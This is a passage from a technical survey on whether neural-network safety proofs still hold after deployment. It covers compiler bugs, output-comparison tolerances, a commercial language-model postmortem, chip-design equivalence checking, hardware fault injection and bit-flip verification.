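The tools missed all the faults in the first row mainly because they generate networks from standard mathematical operators, and many of these faults appear only with something else, such as ordinary Python code or a setting that changes while the program runs. Li and colleagues used the known bugs to guide a new tool, which found 23 more. The developers confirmed all 23. The benchmark contains only bugs that someone had already found and fixed, so the tools' success rate on undiscovered bugs could be quite different.

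Some faults came from settings. PyTorch's compiler passed the C++ compiler GCC the option -funsafe-math-optimizations, which lets GCC rearrange arithmetic, so the compiled model rounded differently from the original. A safety proof that relies on a fixed order of additions would not hold for a model compiled with this option.

Other faults appear only after several calls. In one case, a model was supposed to return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The compiler had reused code that no longer matched the model's state. Comparing only the outputs of the first call would have missed the fault.

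*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for errors that occur when a compiler reuses code stored from earlier calls. The test runs the same series of calls in three ways: without compilation, with the compiler reset before every call, and with its stored code kept. It then repeats a failing call with the same inputs and model state, once with the stored code and once after a reset, to confirm that the stored code caused the failure. In one example, a function that adds 6 and 3 correctly returns 9. A second function with the same structure should multiply them and return 18, but it also returns 9 because PyTorch reuses the code for addition.

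Ge and colleagues found 117 bugs in four machine-learning frameworks, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. A deployment environment therefore includes what the compiler has stored from earlier calls. A developer who wants a proof to cover the running program can avoid depending on this stored state by compiling once, before deployment, and not letting the program recompile or switch code later.

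They also used 50,074 test cases to measure how much each kind of check contributes. Looking only for crashes caught 31 failures. Comparing the compiled and uncompiled outputs raised the total to 354, with three false alarms. The full set of checks, which included mathematical rules that results must obey, caught 539, with four false alarms. Such rules can expose an error that all the runs share. These numbers count failing tests, many of which may have the same cause. For example, *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) reports 2,034 cases that exposed bugs in three compilers, but sorts them into only three types of bug.

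### How large a difference counts as an error?

Rounding makes correct programs disagree slightly, so a differential test needs a tolerance, the largest difference it accepts. Suppose a tester compiles eight models. Four compile correctly, and rounding changes their outputs by 0.000002, 0.00003, 0.0004 and 0.002. Compiler faults change the outputs of the other four by 0.00008, 0.0007, 0.005 and 4.

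| Tolerance | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

No tolerance separates the two groups, because the largest rounding difference exceeds the smallest fault.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, tested TVM and ONNX Runtime for two weeks each, using a tolerance of 0.001, and found 56 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 42, of which 36 caused crashes and 6 caused inconsistent results. Silent errors therefore made up 14% of the confirmed bugs, compared with 41% in PyTorch's bug reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the compilers differ, but a tolerance that hides small errors would lower this share.

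Checking special values separately can catch more errors. If a compiler turns 0.0002 into 0, the difference is within a tolerance of 0.001, but a later layer that divides 1 by this number will produce infinity instead of 5,000. Ge and colleagues therefore flag any case where one run gives zero and the other doesn't. They report few false alarms, but don't report how many failures their checks missed.

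Even with a better tolerance, comparing outputs doesn't test a safety property. In ACAS Xu, for example, property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" from getting the lowest score. Suppose it scores 0.0213 in the reference model and the lowest of the other advisories scores 0.0210. If compilation lowers the "clear of conflict" score to 0.0209, the change of 0.0004 passes a tolerance of 0.001, but the program now violates the property. A fault that doubled every score would fail the comparison but leave the order of the advisories unchanged, so the property would still hold.

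To test whether a compiled network preserves a property, a benchmark should run it on inputs that the property covers and check directly that the outputs are in the allowed set. The most useful inputs are those where the reference model's margin is smallest, because it takes the least error to cause a violation there. This check needs no tolerance, but passing it doesn't prove that the property is preserved.

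### A compiler fault in a commercial service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude language models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The first sent requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. The second was a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third came from XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips.

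At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks at random among the most likely ones. Anthropic's models computed these probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA could run some of the operations in 32 bits to save time. Because only some operations used the extra precision, their results sometimes differed on which token was most likely. For example, 0.4000 and 0.4004 round to the same bfloat16 number but remain different in 32 bits. This mismatch sometimes removed the most likely token from the list of candidates.

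Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also hidden a deeper bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the likeliest tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this routine sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the routine, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers' test code gave correct results on a CPU. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact routine and ran some additional operations in 32-bit precision.

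Anthropic's usual checks before a release include benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of servers or users. These checks missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token does not always lead to a wrong final answer. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

The routing bug could be hard to detect from test scores because it at first affected only about 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, a model that normally scores 80% on a test would have lost only 0.64 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine.

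Testing the faulty routine directly would have been more sensitive than grading answers. The routine's candidates must include the most likely token for any model and question, and a program can check this millions of times. But because the bug depended on the surrounding operations, the check would have to run inside the deployed program, on the production chips and with many batch sizes. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The compiler bug did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, an example of the variation between providers covered in the section on language models.

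### Computing only the digits that matter

The technology company Galois is trying to prevent such disagreements by changing the arithmetic. Its *DARQ* describes a project for networks whose results on an embedded chip may differ from those on the developer's computer. The project uses lazy arithmetic, which computes a number's leading digits first and computes more only if they are needed to decide which side of a boundary the number is on. For example, if the number is 1.376 and the boundary is 1.5, the first digit shows only that the number is between 1 and 2. The second shows that it is between 1.3 and 1.4, which is below the boundary, so the computation can stop. A boundary of 1.38 would require a third digit.

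If every decision in a network came out as it would in exact arithmetic, a proof over the real numbers would apply to the running program, provided the proof depends only on those decisions, such as which class scores highest. However, DARQ is still a software prototype. Galois says it can cut computation by up to 99% but describes no experiment to support this figure.

The prototype can already analyse a network before deployment and find where it is sensitive to numerical error. A benchmark of deployed networks could use this analysis to choose its test inputs, because a low-precision chip is most likely to get a decision wrong when that decision needs many digits.

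## Checking that a chip design computes the verified network

Even when a compiler produces the right instructions, the chip still has to carry them out correctly. A chip design goes through several translations, and a mistake in any of them can change a network's output. The risk is greater for accelerators, chips built specially for neural networks, because few have a precise public definition of what their instructions do. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this information is often scattered across design files and informal notes.

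### From a description to gates

Engineers usually describe a digital chip at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog. This description specifies which numbers the chip stores between ticks of its clock and how it computes the next ones. A synthesis program translates the RTL description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other programs then place the gates on the chip.

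For example, the RTL for a ReLU on signed 8-bit numbers can be one line that outputs 0 if x is negative and x otherwise. In the netlist, this can become an inverter on the sign bit and seven AND gates, which let the other seven bits through only if x is not negative.

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions give the same output for every input. The checker builds a circuit called a miter, which feeds the same input to both descriptions, compares their outputs bit by bit, and outputs a 1 if any bit differs. A solver then searches for an input that makes the miter output a 1. If there is none, the descriptions are equivalent. If the calculation takes several clock cycles, the checker can copy the circuit once per cycle, much as a software verifier unrolls a loop.

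According to *FormalRTL* (2026), chip companies usually write a reference model in C or C++ and use commercial tools to prove the RTL equivalent to it. In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that also accepts PyTorch code. They tested it on the dot product of two vectors, each with two 8-bit integers. They wrote the hardware version in Verilog and converted it to a netlist with Yosys, an open-source synthesis program.

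With an 8-bit output, EquivFusion proved the netlist equivalent to the PyTorch code. With a 32-bit output, it found a counterexample, which Zhu and colleagues trace to sign extension, how a chip widens signed numbers. In a signed 8-bit number, the bits 11111111 mean −1. Filling the extra 24 bits with ones keeps the value at −1, but filling them with zeros gives 255. The last eight bits are the same either way, so this kind of error doesn't show up in an 8-bit output.

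The 8-bit proof also doesn't show that the netlist matches a real-valued network. If all four integers are 100, the exact dot product is 20,000, which doesn't fit in 8 bits. Both versions keep only the last eight bits and return 32. An equivalence check can show that the chip keeps a safety property only if the reference is a quantised network that has the property under the chip's bit widths, rounding and overflow rules.

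### Proving one arithmetic unit

The dot product has only 32 input bits, so a computer could test all 4.3 billion combinations in under a minute. Gao and colleagues proved a result about Gemmini that testing could not establish. Gemmini is an open accelerator from Berkeley with a 16-by-16 grid of identical units. Each unit multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running total.

The TensorLift tool extracts a bit-level description of each instruction from the RTL and simplifies it until the arithmetic is recognisable. For one Gemmini unit, it reduced the description from 686 lines to 49. An SMT solver then proved in about 25 milliseconds that the simplified multiply-accumulate operation matches the bit-level one for all 2⁶⁰ input combinations. Testing them all at a hundred million per second would take 365 years. The proof covers all 256 units because they are identical.

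The proof covers the simplification and relies on an earlier tool for the extraction, which Gao and colleagues describe as exact by construction. Their proofs also cover how Gemmini copies data and 13 parts of a second accelerator, VTA. They checked pooling, one convolution method and longer load-and-store sequences only by comparing them with simulator results. A later stage, which assembles the pieces into a full specification of the accelerator's instructions, has no formal proof.

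TensorLift also derives its specification from the design, so if an engineer wired a multiplier incorrectly, the specification would match the faulty multiplier. Someone still has to compare the specification with what the verified network requires.

### Why a correct unit can give a wrong network

Suppose someone has proved that a unit always correctly adds each product to a running total and clips the total to the range from −128 to 127. A neuron has three inputs of 10 and the weights 10, −10 and 10, so its output should be 100. The safety property requires an output of at least 50.

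| What the rest of the chip does | Running total | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 100, 0, 100 | holds |
| Adds the negative product last | 100, 127, 27 | fails |
| Starts from −60, left over from another neuron | 40, −60, 40 | fails |
| Loads the second weight again instead of the third | 100, 0, −100 | fails |

The unit works correctly in every row. A wide enough register would fix the second row by preventing the clipping, but it wouldn't help with the last two.

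Extending the proof from the unit to the neuron also requires showing that the total starts at zero, that every product enters it exactly once and in an acceptable order, that each weight and input arrives before the unit needs it, and that the chip reads the total only after the last addition. Applying the unit's proof once per product then gives the neuron's output. An ACAS Xu network needs 13,000 multiplications for one decision.

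The weights also have to fit on the chip. Most ACAS Xu layers have 50 inputs and 50 neurons, so a program for Gemmini's 16-by-16 grid would have to cut each layer's weights into 16 tiles. It would load each tile from memory, run it, and combine partial sums from four tiles for every neuron. If any address in this schedule is wrong, the chip could do correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers.

Specifications can be wrong about such details. Gemmini has three separate groups of settings for loading data, each with its own spacing between rows in memory. Gao and colleagues found that an earlier, hand-written specification assumed a single shared group. That specification therefore gives wrong results for programs that load two matrices with different spacings, as programs often do when multiplying large matrices in tiles.

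A timing assumption can also limit what a check covers. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which presents an AI agent for research, reports a matrix unit whose RTL and netlist both matched a Python model bit for bit in simulation. The design requires each tile's weights to arrive over exactly eight clock cycles, and the test program always sends them that way. If the surrounding chip sent weights for seven or nine cycles, the check would no longer apply.

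Control logic is also much harder to analyse than arithmetic. After TensorLift's simplification, the description of Gemmini's main controller still has 759,360 lines, compared with 49 for an arithmetic unit. Zhu and colleagues say EquivFusion is not meant for designs that are mostly control logic. For those they recommend hardware model checking, which tries to prove that a circuit never reaches a forbidden state, however long it runs. But according to *Neural Model Checking* (2024), even small circuit modules can take days to check, so engineers often cover only a limited number of clock cycles.

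### Testing the whole design

Simulation can include the control logic and memory traffic, but it covers only the inputs tested. In *BitLogic*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2026) tested networks that use lookup tables instead of multiplications. The network they prepared for hardware has 8,000 nodes, each of which reads four bits and looks up a one-bit answer. They generated designs for two FPGAs (chips whose logic a user can reconfigure) and simulated the RTL on the full MNIST test set, where every prediction matched the Python version's.

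Bührer and colleagues call this agreement bit-exact, but they compared only the predicted class and did not program a physical FPGA. They argue that the designs must match because the generator copies the trained tables directly. This argument is plausible, but it is not a machine-checked proof. They found no mismatch in 10,000 images, which gives 95% confidence that the designs disagree on fewer than 0.03% of similar images. That bound may not apply to the altered images that a robustness property also covers, because they may not resemble the test set.

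Some tests are weaker still because they measure only accuracy, and a chip could match the software's accuracy while making different mistakes. *A Time-Multiplexed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator with Pipelined Readout for FPGA Inference* (2026), for example, describes a test that compares the simulated chip's answers on 1,000 MNIST images with the correct labels.

Testing a whole network can reveal problems that unit checks miss. *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024) reports simulations in which two accelerators ran part of the image classifier MobileNet-V2. Accuracy fell from 92.40% to 10.35% with the original designs. Changing how the designs represented numbers brought it back up to 91.20%.

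### Writing the safety property as a circuit

A circuit can preserve a safety property without being equivalent to the verified network, so a checker could instead verify the property directly on the circuit. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, by Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), did this for networks whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. Each neuron compares its inputs with their weights and outputs +1 if at least half match. They wrote the network and the property as one Verilog circuit and used hardware tools to search for a violation.

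For a digit classifier with 300 hidden neurons, Cheng and colleagues proved in about two minutes that two particular classes can never both score at least 90% of the maximum. A similar proof for a traffic-sign classifier with 1,500 hidden neurons took 31 minutes. When they lowered the threshold from 95% to 60%, the solver reached its 90-minute limit without an answer. They suspect that the property starts to fail near 60%, which would make it especially hard to prove or disprove there.

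Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks made of two-input logic gates, so verification doesn't have to account for rounding. They used a solver to look for the confidence level above which changing only a person's gender or ethnicity never changes the prediction. On four of five datasets, the solver found this level within eight hours for every network, up to 900 gates. On the fifth, it succeeded only up to 300 gates.

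These proofs establish safety properties of circuits, but the circuits are direct translations of the networks, with no memory to load weights from and no controller to reuse one arithmetic unit for thousands of multiplications. The proofs would also hold for a chip that implements the same gates, but extending them to an accelerator like Gemmini would require further proof.

### No benchmark yet

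There appears to be no public benchmark for checking neural networks' safety properties in chip designs. The closest contest is for hardware model checkers. In *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) describe a collection of 20,532 tasks, from which they selected 640 for the main safety tracks. They do not identify any group of neural network tasks.

The collection might contain a few such tasks under other names. SoSy-Lab's *From Programs to Circuits* (2026) describes translating C programs from SV-COMP into circuits for hardware model checkers. Task names in a list by Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) suggest that the 2024 contest already included translated programs. The same method could turn NeuroCodeBench into labelled circuits fairly quickly, but the circuits would represent the C code, not an accelerator that runs it.

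Researchers still mostly treat hardware verification and neural network verification separately. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) lists one session on each, and no title in either session is about checking a network's safety on a chip design.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is supporting a project on this problem called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification". ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists it among 15 active seed projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Edoardo Manino, first author of the NeuroCodeBench papers, and Mirco Giacobbe, first author of the 2019 study of how many bits a network needs, lead the project. ARIA lists no results from it so far.

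### What a benchmark would need

Open designs are already available. Gemmini, VTA and Nvidia's NVDLA all have public RTL. Each task would also need the program that runs the network, the contents of memory and any assumptions about timing, because the design alone doesn't determine the output. The tasks could grow in steps:

| Task | What it adds |
|---|---|
| One multiply-accumulate unit | Bit widths, rounding and clipping |
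| One neuron on one unit | Resetting the total and ordering the products |
| One layer on a grid of units | Tiles, memory addresses and partial sums |
| A complete ACAS Xu network | Passing results between layers |

Labels are harder to obtain for chip designs than for C programs. If simulating the chip takes one second per input, testing all 16,807 inputs in the smallest ACAS Xu region from the section on quantised networks takes under five hours. Testing the 418 million inputs in the largest takes 13 years. Even then, the test covers only one starting state and one pattern of memory delays, so a "safe" label also needs either a proof that the starting state and delays can't affect the output or a design that fixes them.

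Unsafe tasks are easier to make because a benchmark builder can plant control faults like those in the table of running totals and confirm each violation in simulation. Some planted faults should change the output without breaking the property, to test whether a tool can recognize that a design is safe even when it isn't equivalent to the verified network.

A benchmark of verifiers should also require evidence for "safe" verdicts. SV-COMP doesn't require it for floating-point programs, but the hardware contest's bit-level safety track counts a "safe" verdict only if a separate program confirms the tool's certificate. Across the bit-level tracks, the checks rejected 9 of 992 certificates of safety and 23 of 833 counterexamples.

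A benchmark of deployed chips would need evidence covering every translation from the verified network to the netlist. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, built such a chain of evidence for a theorem about a switching network, which routes data between inputs and outputs. One person directing AI agents went from an empty repository to a design submitted for manufacture in five weeks. The proof assistant Lean checked the step from the specification to parts of the design, and SAT-based equivalence checks covered the steps to the netlist. In the first submitted version, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from Lean-checked parts, and AI agents wrote the RTL for the rest.

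Hickey used different checkers for different steps partly because no public tool could import general Verilog into Lean. *Rtl2lean* (2026) presents a translator to Lean from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog, so Lean may soon be able to cover more of the chain. Doing the same for a neural network would still require proofs about its schedule and memory traffic.

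## Measuring safety under hardware faults

A proof about a chip design holds for a physical chip only if the chip behaves as designed. A chip may be defective when it leaves the factory or wear out later, and radiation can flip a stored bit. A network can therefore satisfy a safety property on one chip and violate it on another of the same model. Most benchmarks in this section evaluate a network running with a hardware fault.

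### How often chips go wrong

In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) distinguish transient from permanent faults. A transient fault occurs when a particle, such as a neutron from cosmic rays, deposits enough charge to flip a bit without damaging the chip. A permanent fault is a lasting flaw, such as a manufacturing defect or wear, but it may cause errors only at certain temperatures or after certain instructions.

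Many errors have no effect, for instance because the program multiplies the corrupted number by zero. Others crash the program, which at least alerts someone. In silent data corruption, the program finishes normally and returns a wrong result without warning.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have defects that factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, and Meta (2025) reports a similar rate of one device per thousand. Processors known to be faulty gave a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days.

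These figures are probably too low, because operators can count only the faulty chips they find. According to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), standard stress tests at ByteDance missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Of the 23 defective GPUs in the study, only a quarter had shown errors before deployment and 40% first showed them after about a year, so a test on delivery isn't enough. The GPUs' own error counters and temperature readings looked normal.

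### One flipped bit in two formats

The 32-bit floating-point format stores an exponent by adding 127 to it. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, which is 254. The exponent is then 254 − 127 = 127, so the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes its value by 128. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/127, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64. The flip turns it into −64, which represents about −0.50.

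A flip in a stored 8-bit integer weight therefore does limited damage, while one in a 32-bit floating-point weight can swamp every other number in the layer. This is an advantage of integers, but it doesn't make them safer in general. Only one of the 32 possible flips makes a floating-point 0.5 huge (1.7 × 10³⁸). Another doubles it, the sign bit turns it into −0.5, and the other 29 leave it between 0 and 0.75. A simple range check would also catch 1.7 × 10³⁸ but miss −0.50, which looks like any other weight. Either error could break a safety property, depending on the margin. This comparison covers only stored weights, but faults can also occur in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

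### Injecting faults

Waiting for natural faults would take too long, so testers cause them on purpose, usually in software or simulation. This is called fault injection.

At the application level, the tester changes a weight or a layer's output in a framework such as PyTorch. This is fast and takes little computation, but the framework doesn't model the wires or control circuits that could fail. At the instruction level, the tester corrupts memory or the result of an instruction while the compiled program runs. This tests the real software, but Nabil, Saied and colleagues point out in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* that it requires working hardware and represents faults outside the main processor poorly.

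At the circuit level, the tester forces a wire or register in a simulated chip to a wrong value. This can reach almost any part of the design, but it is slow. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an accelerator for satellites, reports 100,000 fault injections per scenario, using smaller layers than in its other tests because gate-level simulation took so long. Nabil and colleagues saved time by running only the accelerator's design on an emulator, a machine built to imitate chips, and replacing the main processor with software. This was 1,000 times faster than simulating the whole system.

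Irradiating a real chip is even more realistic, but it is expensive, can damage the chip, and is possible only once the chip exists.

### A shared set of networks

Results from different studies are hard to compare because each study trains its own networks, and training affects how many faults a network tolerates. Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN's Resilience*, propose a common set of 16 image networks. The team comes from Politecnico di Milano, Politecnico di Torino and the University of Lyon. They describe each network along six axes:

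| Axis | Examples |
|---|---|
| Software framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
| Hardware platform | CPU, GPU, FPGA |
| Task | Classification, segmentation, object detection, regression |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs) |
| Training process | Optimiser, learning rate |
| Number format | 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, 8-bit integers |

The suite includes the training recipes and the list of injected faults, so other researchers can repeat the tests exactly. In the first experiments, each fault holds one bit of a weight at 0 or 1. A fault is "masked" if the scores stay identical, "non-critical" if they change but the predicted class is still correct, and a "silent data corruption" if the prediction becomes wrong.

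For ResNet20, a small image classifier, 41.65% of faults were masked in PyTorch and 46.65% in TensorFlow. The results for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, are more puzzling:

| Framework | Masked faults | Critical faults |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 79.9% | 1.35% |
| TensorFlow | 88.69% | 2.31% |

The TensorFlow version was unaffected by more faults but also had more critical ones, so which version is more resilient depends on the measure. These experiments changed weights in software, so they provide little evidence about hardware.

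### A fault in the multiplier

In *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) injected faults into the integer multiplier of a small processor. Each fault held one wire permanently at 0 or 1. They tested a random sample of 1,174 of the 3,216 possible faults, which gives a 3% error margin at 99% confidence.

The researchers used a lookup table to avoid most of the slow simulation. Two 8-bit numbers have only 65,536 possible combinations, so they simulated the faulty multiplier once for each combination and had a GPU look up the products. Each image then took 7 to 8 milliseconds, so running 2,000 images with each of the 1,174 faults takes about five hours per network.

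| Network and images | Accuracy without a fault | Average accuracy with one fault |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.60% | 17.89% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 90.60% | 16.92% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.80% | 20.79% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 20.49% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 93.10% | 26.29% |

Most faults either did little harm or reduced the network to guessing, so hardly any produced an accuracy near these averages. Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. MobileNet's average of 17.89% would result if about a tenth of the faults had no effect and the rest reduced it to guessing.

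Porsia and colleagues conclude that quantised networks may be less robust than earlier studies suggested. Their results are good evidence that injecting faults only into weights can miss serious failures. But they didn't compare against a floating-point multiplier, so the results don't show that 8-bit networks are less robust than 32-bit ones. This processor also uses the same multiplier for every product in a convolution. A defect in one unit of a 256-unit accelerator would affect fewer of the products.

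### What a misclassification rate hides

Suppose a tester runs an ACAS Xu network on 1,000 inputs covered by property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict". Two faults have these effects:

| Fault | Advisories changed | Typical change | Violations of property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Weak left to strong left | 0 |
| B | 5 | Strong left to clear of conflict | 5 |

Fault A causes a misclassification rate ten times higher than fault B does, but only fault B causes the network to indicate that an aircraft on a collision course has nothing to avoid.

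The segmentation test of Bolchini and colleagues has a similar weakness. It counts a fault as tolerable if fewer than 1% of the pixels change and no class appears or disappears. In an image of 500 by 500 pixels, a distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 tall covers 0.96%. If a fault erases this pedestrian while another remains in view, the class "person" is still present, so the test counts the fault as tolerable.

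A fault can matter even if it leaves the class unchanged. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) separates faults that only shift an accelerator's numerical output from those that change the class. A shift that removes most of the margin is harmless on the tested input but could violate the property on a nearby one. Faults can also cause hangs, which *Safe-NEureka* counts separately because an accelerator that stops responding gives no output. A safety benchmark should do the same, and should also separate faults that the system detects from those that have no effect, because detecting a fault gives the system a chance to switch to a backup.

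### Proving a property for every fault of one kind

Random injection can miss a rare but dangerous fault, and it offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the most harmful bit to flip. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs in a region no matter which bits, up to n of them, are flipped in any one weight or bias.

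Checking each fault separately would be very slow. A network with 129,900 8-bit parameters has about 1 million possible single-bit faults, and 21 million if up to four bits of a parameter can flip. BFAVerifier checks many faults at once. In an example from the paper, a 4-bit weight has the value −1, or 1111 in binary. One flip can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool replaces the weight with two ranges, one from −5 to −2 and one containing only 7, and computes bounds on the network's outputs for each. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range in half and tries again.

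This step proves most parameters safe. For the rest, the tool writes an exact optimisation problem with a yes/no variable for every possible faulty value. Exactly one of these variables must be "yes". The Gurobi solver then either finds a violation or shows there is none. For 8-bit networks, the first step took about 15 GPU hours across the digit experiments, compared with 488 for checking faults one by one.

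The full method settled all 2,160 problems on twelve small digit classifiers with 30 to 250 hidden neurons, either by showing that the problem was safe or by finding a violation. Zhang and colleagues give details for only one configuration (8 bits, one flip and an unaltered image), in which 51 of 120 problems were safe and 69 had a violation. The next table shows the results for larger digit classifiers and for ACAS Xu, with one, two or four wrong bits and an hour per problem.

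| Networks | Parameters | Proved safe | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 109,700 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 129,900 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 13,305 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

Every ACAS Xu problem used a property that the tool could prove without faults, so one faulty parameter was enough to break the property in 81% of cases. The networks were retrained versions of the originals, and the bounds could prove few properties of the originals. The labels suggest that the problems based on property 3 require one particular advisory. If so, a change from weak left to strong left counts as a violation, although property 3 itself allows it.

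The results also show that an average over parameters can be misleading. In the problems based on property 3, the first step proved at least 99.7% of parameters safe on average, but 100 of the 102 problems had a violation. If 13 of a network's 13,305 parameters are vulnerable, a tester who corrupts a randomly chosen parameter 1,000 times has a 38% chance of never hitting a vulnerable one.

The proofs cover only one faulty parameter at a time, not combinations such as the roughly 88 million pairs of parameters in an ACAS Xu network. They assume that only the weights and biases are quantised and that the calculations use floating point, so they don't apply directly to a chip with integer arithmetic. They also don't cover a broken multiplier or controller. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons and 6 million parameters, but checked only a random sample of the parameters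 in those networks.

### A score holds only for the faults assumed

Every result so far depends on a fault model, a description of which faults can occur and what they do. A popular model treats a fault as a wire stuck at 0 or 1 because this is easy to simulate, but Mitra and colleagues call such models grossly inaccurate for real defects. They say researchers have validated models of radiation-induced flips in flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits) on real hardware, but have no accurate model for manufacturing defects.

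Real defects are less regular than those modelled by the lookup table in the multiplier study, which always returns the same wrong product for the same two numbers. Vavelidou and colleagues tested more than 3,000 suspect or known faulty servers at Google and analysed 100 on which their tests found errors. The same instruction with the same inputs could give different results on the same chip, depending on what the chip had just been doing, and the lookup table can't represent this. Tests of a single instruction reproduced the errors on only one of the 100 servers.

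The defective GPUs at ByteDance varied just as much. When engineers replayed the workload that had revealed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others failed as rarely as once in 100 million runs. One failed only for numbers in certain ranges, and its errors averaged below 0.001.

Results also depend on the assumed number of faults. In tests of NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator, Nabil and colleagues report an accuracy loss of about 10% with one fault and 95% with 32 at once.

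A benchmark should therefore publish its fault model with every score, just as it should specify the deployment environment. It should score faults in memory, arithmetic and control logic separately. It could also include errors recorded on real defective chips. These would represent only a sample of possible defects, but using them would not require guessing what the errors look like.

### Comparison with the car industry's standard

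Carmakers already have a standard for random hardware faults, ISO 26262. It sorts safety requirements into levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. One of its measures is the expected rate of faults that violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake without a reason", in FIT (failures per billion hours). *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, gives targets of under 10 FIT for ASIL D and under 100 for ASIL C. Two other measures are the share of dangerous faults that the system prevents or detects, one for single faults and one for faults that stay hidden until another occurs. For hidden faults, the chipmaker Renesas gives an ASIL D target of over 90%.

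Texas Instruments (2021) estimates 19.08 FIT of safety-related faults for one of its automotive chips, of which 3.67 FIT could violate a safety goal. The single-fault measure is therefore about 81% (1 − 3.67/19.08).

Fault injection could be used to estimate this failure rate for a neural network. Suppose the network's memory has 1,000 bit flips per billion hours, 2% of them would violate the safety goal, and the system catches 90% of those. The remaining failure rate is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 failures per billion hours, or 2 FIT. Random sampling is more suitable here than in a proof because the target allows a small failure rate. If 1,000 random flips cause no violations, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of flips would cause one, which limits the rate to 3 FIT even without any detection.

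This approach improves on a misclassification rate because it counts only dangerous failures and weights them by how often they occur. But the result is only as accurate as the assumed fault rates. If one Google chip in a thousand is silently faulty and gives wrong outputs at the median rate, the average over all chips is 820 wrong outputs per billion hours. This shows that silent defects are too common to leave out of the calculation, although the figure can't be compared directly with a target of 10 FIT because many wrong outputs are harmless and cars use different chips with more protection.

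ISO 26262 also doesn't cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken, according to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level*. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards such as perception failures, as Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) explain in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*. A network could therefore meet the 10 FIT target and still violate its safety property on a chip with no faults.

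## Language models, whose safety is measured by sampling

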